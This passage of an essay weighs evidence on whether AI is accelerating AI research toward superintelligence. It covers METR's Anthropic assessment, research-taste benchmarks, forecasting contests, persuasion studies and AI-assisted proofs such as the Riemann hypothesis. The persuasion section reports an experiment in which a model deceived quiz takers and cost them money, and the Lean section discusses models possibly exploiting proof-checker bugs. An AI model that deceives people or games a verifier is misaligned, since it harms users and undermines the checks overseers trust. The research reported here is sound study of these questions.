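The most direct evidence that the loop has started comes from inside Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the result: Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed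 about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, but thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025.

The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the rate of improvement at 1.9 times that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

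Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was able to publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, but even people who saw that material were unsure how to interpret much of it. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration and, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its analysis of bottlenecks. Thorstad's argument is about bottlenecks, and readers have to take METR's word that it found none that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year.

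Anthropic's own statements had been more guarded. Its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company told the public that progress had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2", while it wrote in a private version of the same document that the factor plausibly exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's findings that it had already done so.

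Cotra also calculates, in three steps, how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply the whole acceleration, so they must be arriving two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and the number of experiments grows only as before, then labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times.
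3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models speed up their work about 12 times, close to Cotra's estimate. She compares the speed-up to each researcher living ten days for every day that passes outside. She writes that if it keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

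The calculation also partly supports the sceptics. By Cotra's figures, roughly ten times as much research labour only doubles the rate of progress, because experiments and harder problems use up the rest. For growth to keep accelerating, each new generation of models has to multiply labour enough to overcome that loss again. A single year of data can't show whether one doubling is the early part of an explosion or a one-time gain from automating most of the programming, with the remaining work much harder to automate.

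### Designing experiments and inventing methods

Apart from programming, the work depends largely on what researchers call taste, which includes choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the last two in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight AI research tasks with no published solutions, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested could only propose experiments and draw conclusions, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each run had 40 hours on a single H100, a chip for training AI models. They also recruited 24 human experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

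The main measure is how much computing time a researcher needs to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, whereas doubling previously took 14 months. Because experiments are a likely bottleneck, a machine that needs fewer of them weakens Thorstad's objection.

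The quality of the models' final results did not improve at an accelerating rate in the same way. Regardless of computing time, their scores relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period. Models are therefore getting much faster at reaching results people can reach, but are improving more slowly at going beyond them, which a superintelligence would have to do.

The tasks also gave the models a fast, reliable score to aim for, which real research seldom offers. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. People were better at recognizing when an improvement was only chance. The best human researchers first measured how much scores varied from run to run and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely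 repeated an experiment to check the result.

Jaffe and Sherburn then looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most tuned a known recipe or combined published components, and some changed a component's structure. None contained a structural component new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified one. The models' lack of invention therefore supports Newport less than it might seem to. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention. It is also unclear how much invention AI progress requires, since the transformer drew heavily on already published parts.

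TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problems, which may be the hardest part of taste. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers largely agreed. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for a coin toss. Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure, because a better judge would sometimes disagree with them, but a score this close to chance hardly suggests that the model is a better judge.

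Together these experiments are the best evidence for Newport's view. They show AI making research faster and cheaper, but not yet discovering the kind of method he thinks is missing. They are weaker evidence that it never will. Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks were few and small, and AI has recently proved mathematical theorems that people had failed to prove for decades, so it can produce new ideas where a computer can check them. Nobody yet knows whether that ability will carry over to research where ideas can't be checked quickly.

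Forecasts are very sensitive to how quickly taste improves. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the estimated chance that better taste alone could sustain an explosion rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as quickly in large research projects as it did in their small, easily scored tasks.

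### What experts expect

Surveys of experts give very different impressions depending on the questions. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from a panel of 339 computer scientists, AI company employees, economists and policy specialists. On average, they gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and completes years of research in days or weeks. They gave a slightly higher chance to a slow scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant.

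Earlier that year, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked 475 people, about two thirds of them academics, whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence. Seventy-six per cent said this was unlikely or very unlikely. Sceptics can fairly cite this result against the idea that bigger models are enough. It is weaker evidence about recursive self-improvement, in which the approaches would change.

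In the largest older survey, the forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some estimated when unaided machines would accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked the same about every *occupation*, and their forecast gave the same chance by 2116. The two questions sound much alike, so forecasts that differ by 69 years can't be very precise. Both dates were earlier than those from the previous year, which were 2060 and 2164.

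Few surveys have covered superintelligence itself. Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked about it in 2012 and 2013, and their 170 respondents typically gave a 75% chance that it would arrive within 30 years of human-level AI. All these surveys predate METR's assessment of Anthropic and the experiments on research taste, so they don't show how the respondents would judge that evidence.

Commentators writing after the METR assessment still disagree widely. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or some bottleneck could intervene. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Williams cites the same assessment but remains doubtful,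 because the enthusiasts predict the largest and fastest transformation in human history, a claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

Even Todd extrapolates only to machines that do the work of Anthropic's researchers, which would not yet be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. A forecast of when AI will match the most capable humans can't establish how far AI could surpass them.

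## Whether there is room above the best humans

Some critics say "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, because there are many kinds of intelligence. Others accept the comparison but argue that in several important fields, skilled people already do almost as well as anything could.

### Many kinds of intelligence

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his website The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity the way loudness is, so a machine can't just have more of it. Nobody can rank a parrot, an octopus, a horse and a gorilla from least to most intelligent. A squirrel remembers where it put thousands of acorns, and a pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any mathematician. Kelly expects machines to beat people at many kinds of thinking, but doesn't expect any one machine to beat them at every kind. He compares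 this with physical work, where machines as a group can outrun and outlift anyone, but no single machine can do everything an average body does.

Kelly is right that some comparisons have no answer. If a gorilla is better at some tasks and an octopus at others, which animal is more intelligent depends on how much weight each task gets. But a mind that is better than another at every task is more intelligent whatever the weights. Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority in "practically every field", relies on this kind of comparison, so it doesn't depend on a single scale. Kelly's own list of possible minds includes one that can create "a greater mind", which makes sense only if some minds are greater than others.

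Kelly thinks no machine will meet such a definition, mainly because no design can be best at everything. This is the trade-off argument again, and it has the same weakness, since nobody has shown that humans are near the point where improving one ability must harm another. Kelly also argues that intelligence must be finite because every physical quantity is, and he asks what evidence there is that humans aren't already at the limit. Intelligence may well have a limit, but we can't infer from this where it is. The AI Futures Project compares the idea to seeing that the fastest human runs at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light, which is more than 20 million times faster.

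*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) parodies arguments of this kind by "proving" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One mock argument is that largeness might mean height, weight, volume or some combination of them, so any machine will be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. Another is that people can become as tall as they like by standing on chairs or on one another's shoulders. A third is that no machine is larger than the same machine with a person added.

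The parody is a good reply to the argument from many dimensions. Its claims about measures of size are true but its conclusion is absurd, so nobody should trust the same reasoning about intelligence. The AI Futures Project adds that there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but that Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. However, the parody doesn't show that a superintelligence can exist. Its conclusion is absurd because people have seen machines larger than themselves, but nobody has seen a machine that is better than people in practically every field.

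The joke about adding a person to the machine is less fair. Adding a person always adds size, but it takes evidence to find out whether a person would improve a thinking machine's work, make no difference or get in the way.

### People who use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their scepticism on what people can do with machines. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that the important property is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that people get power mostly from technology. Modern humans are biologically much like their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate, so by their ancestors' standards they are already "superintelligent". Since people will also use AI, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI should be compared with people working with AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI alone would be more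 intelligent.

They allow for exceptions such as chess, where a human paired with a computer can hardly do better than play whatever move the computer suggests. They attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few other areas. They expect people to keep control of the fast parts of a job by building narrow tools for those parts.

A chess grandmaster who copies a computer's moves plays as well as the computer, but only by contributing nothing. To find out whether people still matter in a field, one has to compare a person using the machine with the machine alone. If the two together do no better, the machine has surpassed people in that field, even though a person using it does just as well.

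The optimistic claim also doesn't depend much on whether AI works alone or with people. A cancer drug that a biologist designed with an AI system would cure people just as well as one that the system designed alone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so their argument about partnership is compatible with people and machines together solving problems that people never could have solved alone. Whether AI works alone matters more for jobs and for whether people can keep control.

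Their other argument counts more directly against the optimistic claim. They think AI could leave people far behind at relatively few real tasks, because in many fields most of the remaining error comes from chance, which no amount of intelligence would remove. They give two testable examples, predicting that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They say the forecasting prediction applies particularly to teams of people, especially those with simple automated tools.

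### Irreducible error

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

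Suppose an event has probability *p* and the forecaster says *q*. The expected score is

p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = p(1−p) + (q−p)²

The last term, (*q*−*p*)², is the forecaster's own error, which disappears when *q* equals *p*. The irreducible error, *p*(1−*p*), remains even then. If *p* is 0.9 and the forecaster says 0.8, the expected score is 0.10. A perfect forecaster would say 0.9 and have an expected score of 0.09. Removing the first forecaster's ten-percentage-point error would therefore improve the score by only a tenth.

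Chance also makes such a small advantage hard to detect. The perfect forecaster beats the other by 0.03 each time the event happens and loses by 0.17 each time it doesn't. Ruling out luck usually requires an average advantage of twice its standard error, which would take about 140 independent questions like this one, more than many forecasting tournaments have.

The floor depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose there are 100 elections, and all anyone knows is that incumbents win 70% of the time. The best possible forecast for each is 70%, with an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Then someone finds local polls showing that the incumbent has a 90% chance in 50 of the elections and a 50% chance in the other 50. The expected scores are now 0.09 and 0.25, so the average falls to 0.17, even though the elections are no less random than before. A cleverer forecaster could get the same improvement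 without new polls by noticing a pattern in the old data that everyone else had missed.

Some uncertainty would survive even this. Voters may not have made up their minds, and a general's plans may exist only in the general's head. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a floor exists, but their prediction also requires that trained people are already close to it. That is hard to check directly because each election happens only once and nobody can observe its true probability, so we can learn that forecasters are above the floor only if somebody does better.

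### Whether people are at the floor

The AI Futures Project accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason to think that humans have reached the minimum. It points out that there is no single human level of forecasting. The best forecaster in a village is probably worse than the best in a city of a million, who is probably worse than the best in the world. Evolution didn't select people for forecasting accuracy, so it would be a coincidence if the best forecaster alive were as accurate as any forecaster could be.

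The state of the art in forecasting has also improved several times in a few decades. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began measuring forecasts systematically in the 1980s and later identified superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in scored tournaments. Around 2015 the forecasting platform Metaculus developed better ways of weighting many people's forecasts. According to the AI Futures Project, anyone looking for the limit of human forecasting in 1980 would have chosen professional pundits, and later observers would have chosen individual superforecasters and then teams of them.

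This history is a good reason not to assume that the current best is the limit, but it can't show how much room is left. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting, which it calls a well-chosen example, may have little room for improvement.

A more direct test is to combine two forecasts. If one already used all the available information as well as possible, mixing in the other couldn't improve it on average. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than the consensus of busy prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. But combining the system's forecasts with the market's gave better forecasts than the market alone, so the market's error was not yet as low as it could be. This doesn't prove that a team of the best human forecasters could also be improved on, since such forecasters sometimes beat markets too.

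### AI against the best forecasters

Only live contests, where the outcomes are not yet known, test AI forecasting fairly. Many papers have tested AI on past events and claimed that it matches superforecasters, but *AI Forecasting in 2026* questions these results because information about the outcomes can leak into the data available to the model.

As recently as 2025, AI was clearly worse at forecasting than the best humans. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, tested models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that they seemed to beat the general crowd but did significantly worse than a group of superforecasters. Experts disagreed widely about how long AI would take to catch up. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, mention that the statistician Nate Silver guessed 10 to 15 years,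 while the economist Tyler Cowen guessed one or two.

The contest closest to the one Narayanan and Kapoor describe is a series Metaculus runs between AI systems, or bots, and its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their record of accuracy. In early 2026, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten Pros had three days to forecast each of 99 questions and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots made their forecasts in the last hour and a half, without seeing the Pros' answers. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on these 99 couldn't get a bot onto the team. It then combined the ten bots' forecasts, mostly by taking the median.

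The score for each question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to what happened and p is the probability the Pros gave it. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave 80% to something that then happened, bots that gave it 65% would score about −20, which matches the average score in the second quarter of 2025. Bots that gave it 79% would score about −1.25, which matches the average in the spring of 2026.

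| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes zero |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026). The gap of 0.26 points could easily be chance (p = 0.935), and so could the improvement since spring. In a ranking of individual forecasters, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots also mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

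Results on ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, are similar. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from regular data series such as share prices, which suit a machine that can look up a lot of data quickly. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events. Cassi's was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on these too.

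In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that result. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, mostly working alone, whereas they normally work in teams and update their forecasts as news arrives. People and machines answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for this statistically, and it admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. One older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its instructions.

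The suspicion about copying is partly justified. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, found that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries did significantly worse than the market price. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 on its accuracy index without seeing the price, barely better than the 50 they would have scored by always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored about 71 by repeating it.

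The exceptions were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, which beat the market by similar amounts, although neither result would remain statistically significant after correcting for having tested all 527 entries. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had already singled them out. The superforecasters also had access to market prices, and some cited them in their reasoning, so anchoring on the market doesn't distinguish people from machines.

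Good Judgment's strongest example is a Financial Times comparison of forecasts for US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. An AI system did only as well as the market and relied heavily on market data, while superforecasters have done better than the market. Before a rate cut in September 2025, they stayed at 100% while the market was in the low 90s, but this improved their Brier score, a measure of forecast error, by less than 0.01 relative to the market's. The company also cites the Metaculus Pros' large lead over AI, which lasted until mid-2025 but had nearly disappeared by the spring of 2026.

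Some forecasters have changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes that AI wasn't close to the best human forecasters a year earlier but is now. He attributes this mainly to AI's ability to do research, since a system can do in half an hour what would take him a week. To answer one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This is a way of lowering the floor, because the results were public but few forecasters would have read them. The systems still can't open some web pages and are sometimes overconfident, but these flaws could be fixed.

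### How the forecasting prediction stands

As of December 2026, AI hasn't meaningfully outperformed a team of top human forecasters in a live contest, so the prediction has held so far. In the spring contest, the confidence interval ruled out a bot lead of more than about 2.4 points, roughly the difference between giving 82% and 80% to something that happens. Bots have placed well in tournaments for individuals, though. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that Preseen's system came third, behind two humans, in the spring Metaculus Cup, and in August a bot was leading the summer one. A cup has only about 50 questions, so luck has a large effect on the rankings.

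A tie doesn't show which side is right about the limit, because AI should catch up with people at some point whether they are close to the floor or far above it. If they are close, AI should then stop improving. The bots' score rose by almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026 and by one point in the following season. That looks slightly more like a system approaching a floor, but the margins of error are too wide for one season to mean much. If the bots are still level with the Pros after several more generations of models, the prediction that AI would stop near human level will look very good.

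Cassi's result is some evidence against the strictest version of the prediction, because beating the market requires information or reasoning that its participants lacked. But superforecasters have also beaten the market. This suggests that it is possible to forecast somewhat better than the market, though nobody has shown that it is possible to do much better than the best teams.

The contests also don't quite match the prediction, which concerns geopolitical events. Metaculus includes questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. Most questions resolve within a few months, and an advantage might be larger or smaller over several years. De Neufville notes that the best human forecasters already use AI to find information, so AI may account for some of their skill. That suits Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison, which is between AI and people who use it, but a tie doesn't prove that people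 could keep up without AI.

Solving problems usually depends on another kind of forecast, the conditional forecast. A government choosing a policy needs to know what would happen with and without it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI now equals or beats the best people at ordinary forecasting questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. They are difficult to score because only one of the two futures happens. An AI system could be excellent at predicting who will win an election and still be poor at advising the winner on what to do.

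### Persuasion

Persuasion has no equivalent of the Brier score, so it is harder to say what a limit would look like. A limit must exist, since no choice of words would get most parents to hand their children to a stranger. Narayanan and Kapoor restrict their prediction to persuading people to act against their own self-interest, because many experiments measure something much easier. Their example is *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which tested how well language models could persuade people. In some tests, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. In others, they could donate a £20 bonus to charity, but many people give to charity without a machine persuading them.

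An experiment that Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues published in 2025 comes closer to the condition. People took an online quiz in which correct answers could earn them money, as they chatted with a persuader who tried to steer them towards either the right answer or a wrong one. The persuader was either the 2024 language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn money by succeeding. The model persuaded people more often than the human persuaders did, both when telling the truth and when deceiving them. Its deceptions reduced the quiz takers' accuracy and earnings.

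The people it deceived did act against their own interests, but they didn't know it, and only small sums were at stake. Talking someone into a wrong quiz answer is very different from talking them into giving away their savings. The human persuaders had a reason to try hard but weren't professional negotiators or salespeople. The experiment is therefore good evidence that persuasion isn't limited to what ordinary motivated people can do, but weak evidence about the trained people in the prediction. The AI Futures Project makes the same point about narrow samples when it asks whether someone who had met only the people of one village could have predicted Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan.

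Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion would be hard to test decisively, because no ethics committee would let researchers try to seriously harm people. It therefore remains mostly untested in the form they gave it, though researchers have run several serious tests of their prediction about forecasting.

Their condition also leaves out some of a machine's advantages. They are unsure how far to allow for people's limited patience, which they regard as a minor limitation. But a system no more persuasive than a good salesperson could talk to a million people at once and never get tired. If power is what matters, as they argue, the system would have far more of it than any salesperson, even if people can already achieve as much as is possible in one conversation.

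### Problems with and without a floor

Forecasting and persuasion are also unusually favourable examples for the sceptics. An election forecaster can reason perfectly and still be wrong, because the outcome depends on things nobody can know in advance. But when chemists fail to find a molecule that blocks a certain protein, the reason may be that they haven't looked in the right place. Chance may affect how long the search takes, but it doesn't prevent a better searcher from finding a molecule that exists.

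The distinction matters for the optimistic claim because many large problems include both kinds of task. Designing a cheaper battery is mostly a search problem, while working out how voters will react to a carbon tax is mostly a forecasting problem. A superintelligence might be far better than people at search and only slightly better at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore be right about elections but wrong that AI can leave people far behind in only a few fields. Such a lead would be easiest to see in mathematics, where luck doesn't affect whether a proof is correct.

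## What machines have done against the best mathematicians

Mathematics allows a clearer comparison between machines and the best humans than forecasting does. Specialists have tried and failed to solve its open problems, so a machine that solves one has done what they had not.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled a question from the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a fixed number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem, and human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. In July, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026).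 Much bigger results came in the autumn.

### How a computer checks a proof

Many of the 2026 proofs have been written in Lean, a programming language that makes mathematical arguments explicit enough for a computer to check every step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians add each finished result to a shared library, Mathlib, where later proofs can build on it. Mathlib now has over two million lines.

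Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but people have to check that the conclusion is the one mathematicians intended. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Lean and Mathlib communities, lists four tests for the 17-million-line proof of the hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which was part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code is exactly Mathlib's statement, and several separate checking programs accepted the proof.

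In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains why one checking program isn't enough. Any program may have a bug, but two programs written by different people are unlikely to have the same one. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people wondered whether a model might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner hasn't seen a model do this unless someone asked it to. He still wrote a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness, and the community used it on the Riemann proof.

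### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, have no divisors except one and themselves. They become rarer among larger numbers, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any given number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula overestimates this by 38,263. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how large the error can get. If it is true, the error at a trillion must be below about 1.1 million, and a similar limit applies to numbers too large for anyone to count the primes below them.

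Bernhard Riemann linked the error to the points where the zeta function equals zero. Each relevant zero adds a wave to the count of primes up to *x*, and the wave grows like *x*^β, where β is one coordinate of the zero. The hypothesis is that β is always 1/2, which would mean that every wave grows only like the square root of *x*. Computers had checked trillions of zeros and found no exception, but there are infinitely many, so checking could never prove the hypothesis.

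Mathematicians had already proved a parallel version in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One such proof, by Sergei Stepanov, limits the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated 50 times, there can be at most 20 solutions. Mathematicians detect the repeats by differentiating the polynomial, which measures how fast it changes. Nobody could adapt the argument to whole numbers because they have no obvious equivalent of differentiation.

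Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and the company's model Claude had found a way. According to his account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simplified problem and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the primes. Claude then "far outpaced" him. It made the decisive suggestion, which was to use a long chain of theta lifts (operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another). Each lift would imitate one of Stepanov's repeats, and for primes up to *X* the chain would have √*X* links.

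In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) argues that AI couldn't have done this alone, because an exceptional mathematician steered it for months. His view has some support, since Claude had failed when Anthropic earlier asked it to resolve the hypothesis, though it did find a new partial result about the zeros. But Alpöge hadn't proved the hypothesis without Claude either. Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI, has a 940-page manuscript that may contain a different proof, but he says it is far from ready. The result is good evidence that a mathematician with AI can do what mathematicians alone had failed to do for 167 years, and weaker evidence about what AI can do by itself.

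Nobody yet understands the whole proof. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that it passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Marcus complains that mathematicians have so far learned no general lessons from the proof. That is a fair complaint about the proof's usefulness, but it gives no reason to doubt that the theorem is true.

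The proof also surprised nearly everyone. Kai Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that, by the end of the year, anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Claude did no better, putting the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%.

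### Faster than the supposed limit

In October, an AI proof overturned two beliefs about how fast computers can solve some simple-sounding problems. One problem, 3SUM, is to decide whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to zero. A sensible program takes about *n*² steps, or a trillion for a list of a million numbers. The other, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every pair of towns on a map of *n* towns, which takes about *n*³ steps.

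Computer scientists tried for decades to lower the exponents 2 and 3. They found only savings that grow more slowly than any power of *n*, and many came to believe that nothing better was possible. They then relied on this belief to argue that other problems were hard, by showing that a fast method for one of those problems would also give a fast method for 3SUM. The belief probably also discouraged people from looking for faster methods.

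*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes both hypotheses by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent saves only about 1% of the steps, and overheads could easily cancel that. But the hypotheses ruled out any reduction in the exponents, so even a tiny one refutes them. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams says that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

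### Fluids, planning and quantum computers

People's contributions to the other major results varied a great deal. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Millennium Prize Problem about them asks whether a smooth flow can ever break down, for example by reaching infinite speed at some point. OpenAI announced a solution in September, with its results fully written in Lean. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster had described progress he had made with Alpöge, building on a research programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. So human experts already had a promising approach. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's.

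Linear programming means finding the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. Efficient methods have existed for decades, but the number of arithmetic steps they need can grow with the number of digits in the data. Researchers wanted a "strongly polynomial" method, which is efficient however long the numbers are. OpenAI released an AI solution to this problem on 24 November, together with a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns paths along the edges of many-dimensional shapes. Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls these the two big open problems in optimization.

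The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer usually can't find the answer with exponentially fewer readings of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence proved it with a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model. The system found the proof on the third day of a run. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it. People can therefore already learn from it, which is not yet true of the Riemann proof.

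### Whether AI picks the easy problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, to test whether companies advertise only the few problems that suit their models. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four. The pace was at least 70 times the average rate over those 34 years.

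Neglect can't explain these successes, because many people have thought about problems that papers mention constantly. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so AI's successes there didn't come mostly from finding counterexamples. Fast computers are well suited to that task because they can try a great many numbers, and a single failure disproves a claim about all numbers. The count mixes work by AI alone with work by people who used AI heavily, so it is a better measure of what the technology has done for mathematics than of what machines can do unaided.

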